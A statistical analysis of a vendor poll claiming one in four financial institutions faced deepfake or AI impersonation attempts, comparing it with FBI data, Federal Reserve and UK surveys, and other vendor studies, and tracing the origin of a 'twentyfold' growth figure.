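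The average loss in those 135 complaints was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole. This might mean that AI makes fraud more profitable, or that criminals save their best fakes for the richest targets. It might also mean only that companies with large losses investigate more thoroughly and so are more likely to discover that AI was used. With so few cases, a handful of very large losses could explain the whole difference.

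The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by crime type also doesn't match its total. The types add up to 13,496 complaints, which leaves 8,868, about 40% of the total, without a listed crime type. The losses by type fall short by about $95 million. The problem isn't specific to AI, since roughly a quarter of all FBI complaints are missing from the general breakdown. It is still odd, because an analyst is supposed to choose a crime type before adding the AI label, and the FBI's notes on its data don't explain the gap. Because of these missing complaints, the true number of AI-related business email compromises could be higher than 135.

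The figures can't show a trend yet because the FBI did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024. A rise next year might also partly reflect complainants becoming quicker to suspect AI. The 135 complaints don't show what share of organizations have experienced an incident (the prevalence), because one company may file several complaints, most victims are not financial institutions, and many victims never complain.

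### A larger survey that doesn't ask about AI

Federal Reserve Financial Services, which runs the Federal Reserve's payment services for banks and credit unions, surveys its customers about fraud every year. Its *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) has 403 responses from the last quarter of 2025, nearly five times as many as Tandem's poll. Three-quarters came from banks and the rest from credit unions. The questions went to senior risk experts, and the stated margin of error is six percentage points.

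Several features of this survey would have improved Tandem's. Its main questions about fraud cover the past 12 months. It mentions account holders along with the institution, so respondents know whether to count a deceived customer. It also asks separately about attempts and losses for each payment method. For checks, 63% of institutions reported attempts and 31% reported losses, so a reader who mistook the first figure for the second would think twice as many institutions had reported losses. The ratio may be quite different for deepfakes.

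Tandem did better in one respect, by reporting its "don't know" answers separately. Several Federal Reserve questions offer "never" and "do not know or not applicable" as separate answers, but the charts combine them.

Federal Reserve Financial Services classifies fraud by how it happened. Its main classification first separates payments made by the rightful account holder from those made by an outsider. The account holder may have been tricked or may have been dishonest. An outsider may have taken over the account, altered the payment details or misused stolen account data. A second classification sorts scams by the role the scammer plays, such as a romantic partner, a government official, a relative or the victim's bank.

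Impersonation appears in several places, but not always in its everyday sense. "Impersonated authorized party" means that an outsider has stolen information that gives access to funds, so a criminal who types in a stolen password fits the definition without cloning anyone's voice. Bank impostor scams are closer to the everyday sense, because the scammer poses as the bank to get a customer's money or login details. The share of institutions that described these scams as persistent or increasing rose by 15 percentage points in a year, more than for any other type of scam.

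AI may well have contributed to that rise, but we can't tell from the survey because none of its questions isolates AI or deepfakes. AI comes up in the answers only as a defense, such as software that looks for altered checks or unusual transactions. The word "deepfake" appears once, in the title of an article on the reading list.

The survey does not count deepfakes separately because it classifies a forged email and a faked video call that each lead someone to wire money to a fraudster as business email compromise. Both result in an authorized payment made under deception. This classification makes sense for a bank that wants to stop the payment, since the same check would catch either, and it avoids asking respondents to judge whether a voice was real. However, it means that nobody can use the survey to find out what share of institutions have encountered a deepfake.

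### The same events in different records

The table applies the definitions above to five events at a US bank. The entries are inferences from the published wording, and a regulator or analyst might classify a borderline case differently.

| Event | SAR with the deepfake key term | 36-hour notification | FBI's AI label | Type in the Federal Reserve survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff delete a phishing email that a chatbot wrote | Possible, but unlikely | No | Only if someone complains and mentions AI | An attempt at most |
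| A callback exposes a cloned voice | Possible, if the bank suspects AI | No | Only if someone complains and mentions AI | An attempt at most |
| A clerk wires money after a cloned-voice call | Likely, if the bank suspects AI | Probably not | Only if someone complains and mentions AI | Business email compromise |
| A cloned voice gets a password reset, and the intruder reads customer files | Likely, if the bank suspects AI | Only if a material disruption follows or is likely | Only if someone complains and mentions AI | No clear category |
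| A customer pays a scammer who cloned a relative's voice | Possible, if the bank learns of it | No | Only if the complaint mentions AI | Relative, family or friend scam |

Tandem's question would cover the first four if the respondent had heard about them and suspected AI, and perhaps the fifth. Official records are thinnest for failed attempts, because a bank that lost nothing has little reason to file a complaint and may not file a SAR. Yet a bank needs to know about failed attempts to learn how often criminals try and which of its controls stop them. For that it has to rely on its own logs, what other institutions are willing to share, and surveys such as Tandem's.

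## How far the figure holds beyond the 85 people polled

Getting from the 21 or so people who said yes to the "1 in 4 financial institutions" in Wilson's headline takes five assumptions:

1. The people who said yes were right.
2. The people who said no or didn't know had no attempt to report.
3. Each person stands for a different institution.
4. Institutions that sent someone to the webinar are like those that didn't.
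5. Eighty-five answers are enough for luck not to matter much.

### Luck

Suppose Tandem had picked 85 institutions at random and asked one well-informed person at each. A different 85 would have given a slightly different result, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far such results tend to stray. If pollsters repeated the draw many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The Wilson interval, which takes its name from the statistician Edwin B. Wilson and not from the journalist, works well for small samples:

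(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share who said yes, n is the number of people asked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 21/85 and n = 85, the interval is (0.270 ± 0.094) / 1.045, or about 17% to 35%. Even with a perfectly random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about one in six to one in three. Seven people had high confidence in their employees, and the interval for that share is about 4% to 16% if all 85 answered the question.

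A random sample of 85 would be about as informative about 40,000 institutions as about 4,000, so the size of the industry hardly matters. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, counted 4,238 insured banks and savings institutions in the second quarter, not including credit unions (FDIC, 2026).

These intervals assume random sampling, but Tandem did not pick anyone at random. Pollsters disagree about whether to publish such figures. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the profession's main US body, as calling a margin of sampling error for a self-identified sample "misleading". Guidance from AAPOR (2016) is more permissive and lists the formula for simple random samples among four common ways to state precision for other kinds of sample. AAPOR's code, which Langer also quotes, requires pollsters who publish such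 a figure to describe the model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. It is hard to see how anyone could do that for a webinar audience. The range of 17% to 35% is best read as the uncertainty from chance alone, to which other sources of error would add.

### The 18 who didn't know

The result depends heavily on what one does with the people who gave neither a yes nor a no.

| Treatment | Calculation | Share |
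|---|---|---|
| Count only the yes answers | 21 of 85 | 25% |
| Leave out "don't know" and "prefer not to say" | 21 of 65 | 32% |
| Count every "don't know" as a yes | 39 of 85 | 46% |
| Count the two refusals as well | 41 of 85 | 48% |

Leaving out the 20 people to get 32% also means assuming that their institutions had attempts as often as everyone else's. That is plausible if most of the 20 work in departments that don't hear about attempts. The 46% is right only if there was an attempt at every one of the 18 institutions, and nothing in the poll suggests that.

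The true share could be below 25% or above 48%. Some of the 44 people who said no may work at institutions that missed an attempt, which would raise the upper figure. The question also counted suspicions, so the lower figure may include false alarms. If one in ten institutions with no real attempt had reported one, a result of 25% would correspond to a true share of about 16%.

The "don't know" answers would support Tandem's inference about unrecognized attacks only if people gave this answer more often when their institution had missed an attack than when it hadn't. There is little reason to expect this. An employee who never hears about security incidents will answer "don't know" either way, and a careful security officer may do so on principle, because nobody can rule out a deepfake that went undetected.

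There is a better argument for the same conclusion. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, warns that its figures may systematically underestimate the real level of attacks because organizations can report only those they have detected. This limitation applies to every survey of this kind, and would apply to Tandem's even if nobody had answered "don't know". We can't tell from this how many attacks are missing, but an institution could estimate its own number by sending its staff simulated fakes and counting how many are reported.

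### Counting people as institutions

If several colleagues from one bank attended, the poll contains less information than 85 independent answers would. For example, if every institution had sent two people who gave the same answer, the poll would cover only about 42 institutions, and the interval accounting for sampling error alone would widen to roughly 14% to 39%.

Polling colleagues from the same institution can also shift the figure itself. A bank that has just had a deepfake scare might well send its whole fraud team. If 14 of the 21 people who said yes came in pairs from the same institution, and everyone else came alone, the 21 would represent 14 of 78 institutions, or 18%. If instead the people who said no came in groups, the share of institutions would be higher than 25%.

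Colleagues at the same bank may also give different answers. If a fraud manager says yes and a branch manager says no, the poll records 50% for a bank that had an attempt. One informed person is enough to establish that an institution has had an attempt, so polling whoever attends tends to produce too low a figure. DSIT designs its survey to represent whole organizations rather than their local offices, on the grounds that a business with several sites will usually deal with cyber security centrally.

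The errors bias the figure in opposite directions, and nobody can tell which effect is larger without a list of respondents' employers. If Tandem recorded those employers, it could easily settle part of the question by counting each institution once.

### Who signs up for a webinar on deepfakes

The most doubtful of the five assumptions is that institutions represented at the webinar resemble the rest, because the respondents chose to take part. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), probably the best-known critique of surveys about computer crime, analyzes how this self-selection can affect an estimate.

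Their reasoning carries over to institutions. Say that V institutions have had an attempt and N have not, and that a fraction Vr of the first and Nr of the second take part. The poll will then find a share of

V·Vr / (V·Vr + N·Nr)

If victims and non-victims are equally likely to respond, Vr and Nr cancel out and the poll gives the right answer however few take part. If Vr and Nr differ, the result is wrong, and a bigger poll won't correct it. For rare events, Florêncio and Herley simplify the formula to the true rate multiplied by Vr/Nr, so if victims are five times as likely to respond, a crime looks about five times as common as it is. That approximation is too rough at 25%, but the full formula can be solved for the true share that would produce Tandem's result.

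| How likely institutions with an attempt were to be represented, compared with others | True share behind a result of 25% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 40% |
| Equally likely | 25% |
| One and a half times as likely | 18% |
| Twice as likely | 14% |
| Three times as likely | 10% |
| Five times as likely | 6% |

The calculation counts everyone who didn't say yes as a no. A twofold difference in either direction takes the true share outside the range of 17% to 35%, so a fairly ordinary bias in attendance could cause a larger error than chance in a small sample. Differences this large seem to occur. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner that put the share of people falling for phishing about ten times higher than estimates that didn't rely on surveys, one of which was their own.

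The 25% figure seems more likely to be too high than too low, though this is a guess. Tandem advertised the webinar as explaining how criminals use deepfakes in fraud and which red flags to watch for, so a bank that had recently received a strange call had an obvious reason to sign up. The figure could instead be too low, because the session also suited people who had never encountered a deepfake and wanted an introduction, and a bank with an experienced fraud team might have skipped it.

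Institutions that follow a compliance-software company probably keep better records than most, so they have more suspicious calls to report. That would make the figure too high as an estimate of the attempts that staff notice across all institutions, but more accurate as an estimate of the attempts that happen.

The mix of institution sizes in the poll affects the figure because larger organizations report more attacks. In DSIT's random sample of UK businesses, 42% of the smallest and 69% of large ones had identified a breach or attack in the past year. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes a similar pattern in the US, where national banks were more likely than smaller ones to have seen or responded to a deepfake. Big institutions have more staff for attackers to call, more public executives to imitate and more people watching for attacks.

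In an invented example, half of large institutions and a fifth of small ones have experienced an attempt, and 90% of institutions are small. The true share would be 23%, but a webinar poll in which only 60% of respondents came from small institutions would find 32%. The 90% is realistic because it matches the share of insured institutions that are community banks in the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile*. Tandem's parent company has long served community institutions, so its audience may be closer to the national mix than a typical conference crowd. Size could then be one of the smaller problems. Even so, "one in four institutions" does not mean institutions with a quarter of the country's customers, because a handful of very large banks serve so many of them.

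Pollsters often try to correct a lopsided sample by weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. Tandem charts its respondents' institution types and asset sizes but reports no weighting. A sample of 85 is small for weighting, and weighting by asset size can't correct for whether someone came because of an incident. OPRE (2024), a research office in the US Department of Health and Human Services, notes that the more elaborate methods need "strong assumptions" to remove selection bias. Langer cites several studies in which adjustments did not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

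Random samples have a version of this problem too. DSIT selected 60,011 businesses from a commercial database and ended up with 2,112 in its survey. If the missing businesses differ from those surveyed in ways that DSIT can't see, its result will also be off. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) argues that the usual margin covers only sampling error, and proposes a "total margin of error" that includes errors such as nonresponse. But DSIT began with a list of the businesses it wanted to describe, while nobody has a list of the people who might have come to Tandem's webinar. DSIT therefore knows the size, sector and region of the businesses it failed to reach, and can weight for all three.

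Webinar audiences are probably less likely to misrepresent themselves than the paid online panels that worry Langer most. Some people on those panels claim any job or hobby that will get them into a survey paying as little as 67 cents, and Langer cites research that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 20% of cases on most of the panels it examined. Few people would sit through a session on bank security for so little money, so the 85 probably work where they say they do.

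### A British precedent

In November 2015 Dido Harding, chief executive of the telecoms company TalkTalk, said on BBC radio that nine out of ten major UK businesses had been attacked in the past year. *How many major businesses have experienced a cyber-attack?* (2015), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, traces the claim to a survey the accounting firm PwC ran for the government.

The source was PwC's *2015 Information Security Breaches Survey* (2015), in which 90% of large organizations and 74% of small businesses reported a breach. Respondents chose to take part, and PwC removed the "don't know" answers before calculating percentages. PwC warned readers to be cautious about extrapolating to other businesses. But its report, like Tandem's, sometimes words a finding about respondents as if it applied more widely. It says in one place that nearly nine in ten large organizations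 "surveyed" suffer breaches, but omits "surveyed" in another.

The government then changed its method. For Ipsos' *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2016* (2016), interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,008 businesses between November 2015 and February 2016. They found that 65% of large firms had detected a breach, compared with 24% of all businesses, the great majority of which are small.

Self-selection may not explain the whole drop, because the surveys also differed in other ways. PwC's figure included accidental leaks by staff and, according to Full Fact, combined answers to several questions. DSIT considers the two series impossible to compare because the wording and order of the questions changed along with the sample. Still, the gap between 74% and 24% is very large, and it is in the direction one would expect if firms with something to report were more eager to respond.

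Full Fact points out that companies that have had breaches may be either more or less inclined to take part in a survey, and PwC told Full Fact that businesses may hesitate to discuss breaches. DSIT has a similar worry about organizations that have suffered serious incidents. A bank that had lost millions to a cloned voice might have told its staff not to discuss it, even in a poll. Only two of Tandem's respondents declined to answer, but others may have skipped the question or not taken part in the poll.

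### What a small poll can establish

Florêncio and Herley say of computer-crime surveys that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". That would be too harsh a judgment of Tandem's poll, because much of their argument is about estimates of money lost.

Losses are so uneven that one or two people can determine an average. In a 2006 US Federal Trade Commission survey of almost 5,000 people on identity theft, analysts threw out two implausible answers. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the national estimate, making it about three times as large. Surveys of sexual partners have the same problem. Men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones, which is impossible in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. A small group of men who claim 100 or more partners accounts for most of the difference.

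A yes/no question limits how much one exaggerated answer can distort the result. A man who claims 100 sexual partners when he has had 50 can badly distort an average, but he doesn't change the share of people who have ever had a partner. In Tandem's poll, one wrong answer moves the result by 1.2 percentage points. Florêncio and Herley also warn that habitual liars can badly distort a survey about something rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent an incident, half the reported cases may be false. In Tandem's poll, where about a quarter of respondents said yes, the same 1% would account for about one of the 21 yes answers.

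Their remaining criticisms concern self-selection and disclosure. They would give no weight to surveys that don't disclose their methods, because a reader can't assume that the pollster was careful. Tandem does reasonably well for vendor research. It gives the exact wording of the incident question, the number of people polled and where it found them. To generalize from the result, a reader would also need to know how many institutions were represented and how many attendees didn't answer.

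In the blog post *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, Shostack (2011), a security specialist whom the paper cites in support, largely agrees with it but tries to "carve out, perhaps, a small exception". Shostack separates surveys of what people know, such as their budget, from surveys of what they think, and sees some potential in both. Tandem's incident question seems to ask what people know, but a fifth of respondents didn't know the answer, and a suspicion is closer to an opinion. A commenter on the post, apparently one of the paper's authors, calls surveys "a great tool" when done right.

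A representative sample isn't needed to show that criminals have tried AI impersonation on financial institutions of this kind. Only one of the 21 people has to be right, and it would be surprising if all of them were wrong, given the frauds that have already come to light. But polling whoever is available is a poor way to find out how often such attempts happen.

The finding on confidence also holds up better than the headline figure. People who doubt their colleagues may have been especially likely to attend a session on awareness training, in which case the 8% with high confidence is too low for the industry. But the true share would reach even a quarter only if people with high confidence were nearly four times less likely to attend than everyone else.

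## What other surveys find, and why their figures differ

Since 2024, other organizations have asked questions like Tandem's, and the share of respondents reporting a deepfake has ranged from about a quarter to 85%. The highest figures come from companies that sell protection against deepfakes or other fraud.

### The surveys side by side

Two other surveys followed Tandem's in September 2026. Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection, published one on September 28, and IT Business Net's *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026) reprints its press release. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, ran the other, and *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) reports the results. Gartner had run a similar survey a year earlier (Gartner, 2025).

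The email-security company IRONSCALES commissioned *Beyond Detection* (2025), the survey with the highest deepfake figure. The oldest poll in the table is by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, which published the full results as *Generative AI and the fight for trust* (2024).

Two more surveys asked whether deepfake attacks were increasing. The security company Deep Instinct ran one in April 2025 and gave the results to the news site Axios, which reported them in *Financial sector most susceptible to AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) ran the other with the software company SAS, which summarizes it in *Deepfake fraud surges*.

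| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Respondents | What they reported | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem, 2026 | Compliance software, training | 85 webinar attendees at financial institutions | Suspected or confirmed deepfake, voice-cloning or AI impersonation attempt | No limit | 25% |
| Pindrop, 2026 | Deepfake detection | 250 US security leaders at firms with 1,000 or more employees | Deepfake attack, encountered or suspected | 12 months | 74% |
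| Gartner, 2026 | Research and advice | 297 senior security leaders | Social engineering with a deepfake on a call with an employee | 12 months | 41% audio, 36% video |
| Gartner, 2025 | Research and advice | 302 security leaders in three world regions | Any deepfake attack on people or automated processes | 12 months | 62% |
| IRONSCALES, 2025 | Email security | 500 US IT and security managers and executives at firms with 1,000 to 10,000 employees | "Deepfake-related incidents" | 12 months | 85% |
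| Deloitte, 2024 | Accounting and consulting | 2,190 executives watching a webcast | Deepfake incidents targeting financial and accounting data | 12 months | 26% |
| Deep Instinct, 2025 | AI tools against cyberattacks | 500 security experts at firms with 1,000 or more employees | A rise in deepfake attacks | 12 months | 55% in finance, 43% elsewhere |
| ACFE and SAS, 2026 | SAS: anti-fraud software | 713 anti-fraud professionals worldwide, 23% of them in banking and financial services | An increase in deepfake social engineering | Two years | 77% |

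The last two results don't measure prevalence. Someone can believe that deepfake attacks are increasing without having seen one at work, as some of Deep Instinct's respondents seem to. Only 45% of those in finance said their organization had faced an AI-powered cyberattack in the past 12 months, yet 55% reported a rise in deepfake attacks. Unless some of them didn't count deepfakes as AI-powered cyberattacks, at least 10% reported a rise in attacks that their organization had not faced.

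### What each figure counts

Gartner's 62% covers more than calls to employees. It also includes attacks on software that checks faces or voices, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses* (2025) explains. ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* gives the parts:

- 44% had a deepfake audio call with an employee
- 36% had a deepfake video call with an employee
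- 32% had deepfake audio used against voice recognition
- 30% had a deepfake used against face recognition or identity verification

The shares for the four kinds of attack add up to 142%, so organizations that had any deepfake attack reported an average of 2.3 kinds. The share of organizations where an employee received a fake call is between 44% and 62%. This range is the better comparison for Tandem's 8% for confidence in employees because it excludes attacks on software.

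Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) puts the shares at 43% for audio and 37% for video, each one point away from ITPro's figures. With 302 respondents, one point is about three people, so the difference doesn't affect the comparison. In its conference highlights, Gartner (2025) describes the 62% as organizations with "at least one minor incident", which suggests a low threshold.

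The coverage gives no combined figure for 2026. Poireault (2026), in *CISOs Must Update Incident Response Playbooks for Multimodal Deepfakes*, writes that "almost half" of chief information security officers (CISOs) reported at least one deepfake incident, but the article gives separate shares of 41% for fake audio calls and 36% for fake video calls. The combined share could range from 41%, if every organization with a fake video call also had a fake audio call, to 77%, if none did. The overlap was heavy in 2025, so the lower end is more likely and "almost half" is a reasonable guess.

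Some CISOs may have counted only attacks that caused trouble as incidents. In the 2026 survey, 79% reported an incident of email phishing or business email compromise in the past 12 months. Nearly every organization receives phishing emails, so the other 21% probably didn't count those that a filter or an employee stopped. If CISOs counted deepfake calls the same way, more than 41% of organizations received one.

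IRONSCALES gets to 85% by using a very broad definition, which covers everything from "basic image alterations and doctored emails" to live impersonation. Its examples of altered images include fake profile pictures. Images and emails were the most common types, at 59% each, followed by recorded audio at 52%, recorded video at about 45% and live video at 41%. The live video figure is close to the 36% or 37% that Gartner found in the same year when it asked roughly the same question about video calls.

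IRONSCALES's loss figure is harder to believe. It found that 55% of respondents' organizations had lost money to deepfake or AI-voice fraud within a year, which is about two-thirds of those that had any incident. The FBI recorded 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise in 2025 from organizations of every size. Underreporting seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Two other vendors' figures cover related incidents rather than deepfakes specifically. IRONSCALES's *The Trust Crisis* reports that 88% of organizations had a security incident that "undermined trust in digital communications", based on a survey of 128 decision-makers. Modulate's *The State of Voice Based Fraud 2026* reports that 84% of more than 150 finance and online retail leaders faced "sophisticated voice attacks", which a skilled human impostor could carry out without cloning anyone's voice.

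Pindrop's 74% combines attacks that respondents encountered with ones they only suspected, and the press release doesn't give separate figures. But nearly half of this group reported costs of $500,000 or more, and a quarter reported at least $1 million from a single incident. A suspicious call that came to nothing seems unlikely to cost that much, so either most of the 74% experienced something much more serious, or the cost estimates are unreliable.

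A quarter of 74% is about 18% of all companies surveyed. IRONSCALES found that just over 5% of organizations had lost $1 million or more. The difference may be partly because Pindrop's costs include remediation and staff time as well as direct losses. Palmer calls the whole amount "losses", which could lead readers to think criminals had stolen it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*, uses "costs" and lists stolen funds as one of several consequences, along with data breaches and lost revenue.

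### Deloitte's one in four

Deloitte's result looks almost identical to Tandem's. During a webcast on May 21, 2024, 15.1% of executives said their organization had experienced one deepfake incident in the past 12 months, and 10.8% said more than one. Together they make up 25.9%, or about 567 of the 2,190 people who answered. This figure may be where Tandem got its unsourced "assumption" that roughly one in four organizations had reported an incident, though Tandem doesn't mention Deloitte.

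Like Tandem, Deloitte polled people who had chosen to attend an online session on the subject, so both samples are self-selected. Deloitte also states that it did not validate the answers. Its press release, *Half of Executives Expect More Deepfake Attacks on Financial and Accounting Data* (2024), gives the number polled as "more than 1,100", apparently because only 1,111 people answered one of the later questions.

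Deloitte's question was narrower than Tandem's. It covered a limited period and only incidents "targeting financial and accounting data", so a fake job candidate or a call to the help desk might not have counted. Deloitte's respondents were also more likely to give no answer, with 36.8% choosing "don't know / not applicable", compared with 21% who didn't know in Tandem's poll. Among respondents who answered yes or no, 41% of Deloitte's and 32% of Tandem's reported an incident.

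Deloitte polled executives across industries, while Tandem polled people at financial institutions, so neither the matching headlines nor the drop from 41% to 32% shows whether anything changed between 2024 and 2026.

### Why Tandem's figure is so much lower than Pindrop's

**Time window.** Tandem set no time limit, while Pindrop asked about one year. This can't explain the difference between their figures, because a longer period gives attempts more time to occur and so should have raised Tandem's figure, except where respondents had forgotten old incidents or joined the organization after them.

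**Wording.** How broadly each survey defined its terms explains much of the difference between IRONSCALES's 85% and Gartner's figures for calls, and we can check this against the breakdowns by type. But Tandem's wording was at least as broad as Pindrop's. It covered suspicions, failed attempts and written impersonation, which should have produced more "yes" answers. The word "attack" might also have discouraged some of Pindrop's respondents from counting a clumsy call.

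Respondents' jobs may explain some of the gap. Pindrop asked only security leaders, who probably hear about more suspicious calls than some of Tandem's respondents do. But counting all of Tandem's "don't know" answers as "yes" would raise its result only to 46%, still far below Pindrop's 74%. This difference could explain the rest of the gap only if many of the people who said no were also wrong, which is possible.

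**Size.** Pindrop, IRONSCALES and Deep Instinct surveyed only companies with at least 1,000 employees, and most US banks are much smaller. In the UK government's survey, large businesses were about 1.6 times as likely as the smallest to have identified a cyberattack or breach. If the same ratio held for deepfakes, Tandem's 25% would correspond to about 41% at large institutions. This rough calculation suggests that size could explain all of the difference between Tandem's figure and Gartner's figure for audio calls, but only part of the difference between Tandem's and Pindrop's.

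None of these surveys compares small organizations with large ones, so none directly tests the effect of size. Tandem could make that comparison because it has charted its respondents' asset sizes. But with just 21 "yes" answers, only a very large difference between larger and smaller institutions would stand out.

**Industry.** If anything, Tandem's focus on finance should have raised its result. In Deep Instinct's survey, 45% of financial firms had faced an AI-powered cyberattack, compared with 38% of other organizations. Carl Froggett, Deep Instinct's chief information officer, argues that the industry resists such attacks better because it began investing in security early. Better resistance might reduce the industry's losses, but it wouldn't stop criminals from attempting attacks.

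The companies that sell defenses report higher figures, which fits their commercial interest. Pindrop and IRONSCALES report 74% and 85%, while Gartner reports 62% even with attacks on software included. But the two vendors also surveyed only large companies, and IRONSCALES used a broader definition. The closest comparison is for live video calls, where a vendor found 41% and Gartner found 36% or 37%. This suggests that sponsors affect the headline figure more by choosing what to count than by pressuring respondents. One comparison isn't much evidence, though, and there is no similar breakdown for Pindrop.

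Tandem's poll is an exception to the pattern. Tandem also sells training and exercises on deepfakes, but its poll reported the lowest figure.

In *The Battle Against AI-driven Identity Fraud*, a report by the European identity-verification company Signicat, about 78% of fraud decision-makers agreed that deepfakes are a common way to commit identity fraud. Yet about 75% agreed that deepfakes will never be convincing enough to fool financial institutions. Signicat attributes this inconsistency to a lack of understanding. It could also mean that many respondents agreed with whatever statement they saw.

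The market research firm Censuswide ran both that survey and the one for IRONSCALES. The IRONSCALES results are similarly odd, with 94% of respondents concerned about the threat and 99% confident in their defenses. Respondents can be both concerned and confident, but 99% agreement on any question is suspiciously high. If some respondents tend to say yes whatever the question, every prevalence figure from the same survey will be too high. Neither company reports a check for this, such as asking about an attack that doesn't exist.

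Respondents' jobs and the size of their organizations probably explain more of the gap between Tandem's and Pindrop's figures than the wording of the questions does. Testing this would require a survey of security officers at both small and large banks, all asked the same question.

### Confidence in defenses

The surveys disagree even more about confidence than about prevalence. In Tandem's survey, 8% of respondents had high confidence in their employees, while 73% of IRONSCALES's respondents were "very confident" in their organization's defenses. In Deloitte's poll, 46.5% were confident that their organization could manage deepfake threats to its financial data, 20.1% were not, and the rest didn't know or said the question didn't apply.

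Some of this gap comes from the difference between trusting employees and trusting the organization as a whole. But *The Trust Crisis*, also commissioned by IRONSCALES, found that 60% of security decision-makers lacked confidence in their ability to counter deepfake attacks effectively. That is hard to reconcile with the 99% confidence reported in the company's other survey.

The result most similar to Tandem's comes from the ACFE and SAS, who also asked about the whole organization. In their survey, 7% of anti-fraud professionals said their organization was more than moderately prepared to detect or prevent AI-fueled fraud. The similarity may be a coincidence, but both figures count only respondents who chose a level above "moderate." A scale with a middle option usually leaves fewer people at the top than a choice between confident and not confident.

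### Whether deepfake attempts are becoming more common

In the ACFE and SAS survey of people who work on fraud, 77% of respondents saw an increase in deepfake social engineering, 75% in document forgery with generative AI, and 72% in "deepfake digital injection", which feeds a fake into an identity check. These shares are so close that respondents may have been giving a general impression of AI fraud, which news coverage could create even among people whose own organizations had seen no change.

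Gartner's two surveys are better evidence, because they put similar questions to similar people at the same time of year. They show no increase:

| Deepfake on a call with an employee, past 12 months | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 43% or 44% | 41% |
| Video | 36% or 37% | 36% |

Even with random samples, chance alone could shift such a comparison by about eight points in either direction. A real rise of five points could therefore go undetected, but a doubling could not, unless the two groups of respondents were very different. This comparison doesn't support Gibson's headline, "Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise". The difference between the 62% from 2025 and the 41% from 2026 doesn't show a fall either, because the 62% includes attacks on automated systems.

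IRONSCALES did find growth, but in an earlier period. According to its website, 75% of organizations in its 2024 survey had a deepfake-related incident, ten percentage points fewer than in 2025. The share that encountered live video fakes rose from 30% to 41%, and the share that encountered recorded audio fakes rose from 25% to 52%. Deepfakes may have spread quickly up to 2025 and then reached fewer new organizations. That would fit both vendors' results, but their surveys use different definitions, so they can't establish it.

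Inferring a trend from different surveys is even less reliable, as the figures published in 2024 show. One survey that Barr cites found that just over 10% of companies had experienced deepfake fraud attempts. Deloitte found 26%, and IRONSCALES found 75%. Biometric Update's *Half of global businesses face deepfake attacks, Regula reports* describes a survey by Regula, an identity-verification company, in which 51% of financial services firms reported audio deepfakes. Choosing one of these figures as the starting point and Tandem's or Pindrop's as the end could produce either a steep rise or fall.

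The number of attempts can also grow while the share of organizations reporting them stays flat. An organization that received one fake call in 2025 and ten in 2026 counts once in each year. More than 40% of IRONSCALES's respondents reported three or more incidents in a year, so repeated attempts may be common.

### Where the "twentyfold" increase came from

The best-known figure for growth comes from a speech at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, in which Barr (2025) said that deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold over the previous three years. Wilson later repeated the figure in the article on Tandem's poll. Barr's source, cited in a footnote, was a press release from Signicat, not the Federal Reserve's own data.

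Treasury Today's *Fraud attempts with deepfakes have increased by 2137%* (2025) is a copy of that release, dated February 20, 2025. The release describes a survey of 1,206 fraud decision-makers in seven European countries, but the 2137% increase comes from fraud attempts that Signicat itself detected, not from the survey answers. Deepfakes made up 0.1% of those attempts three years earlier and about 6.5% "today".

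Fintech News dates the 0.1% figure to 2021 and the 6.5% figure to 2024, so "today" meant 2024. FinTech Global's *Signicat report reveals growing threat of AI-driven identity fraud* (2024) covered the underlying report on May 31, 2024, so the "last three years" had ended well before Barr's speech in April 2025.

Signicat's figures are also inconsistent with each other. An increase of 2,137% means the final figure is about 22 times the first, which Barr rounded to twentyfold. Going from 0.1% to 6.5% is a 65-fold increase, or 6,400%. Rounding can't explain the mismatch, because even a starting share of just under 0.15%, the highest that rounds to 0.1%, would mean an increase of at least 43-fold. A 2,137% increase to 6.5% would require a starting share of about 0.29%.

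Signicat's percentage doesn't match the rise in the number of deepfakes either. Signicat's total for fraud attempts rose by 80% over the same period, so a 65-fold rise in the share that were deepfakes would mean about 117 times as many deepfakes. Signicat doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage.

A chart in the same report shows a smaller increase. In data from VideoID, Signicat's product for verifying customers by video, injection attacks rose from 1.5% of fraud cases in 2021 to 7.5% in 2024, a fivefold increase. Injection attacks include prerecorded videos as well as deepfakes, so they need not grow at the same rate as deepfakes alone. Still, the chart suggests that the size of the increase depends heavily on which category is measured. When a category starts with very few cases, its percentage increase can be enormous.

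Signicat's figure, even if correct, would be weak evidence about fake calls to US bank employees, because the company sells identity checks in Europe and mostly detects people trying to pass as customers. Better detection software could also raise the count without any change in what criminals do.

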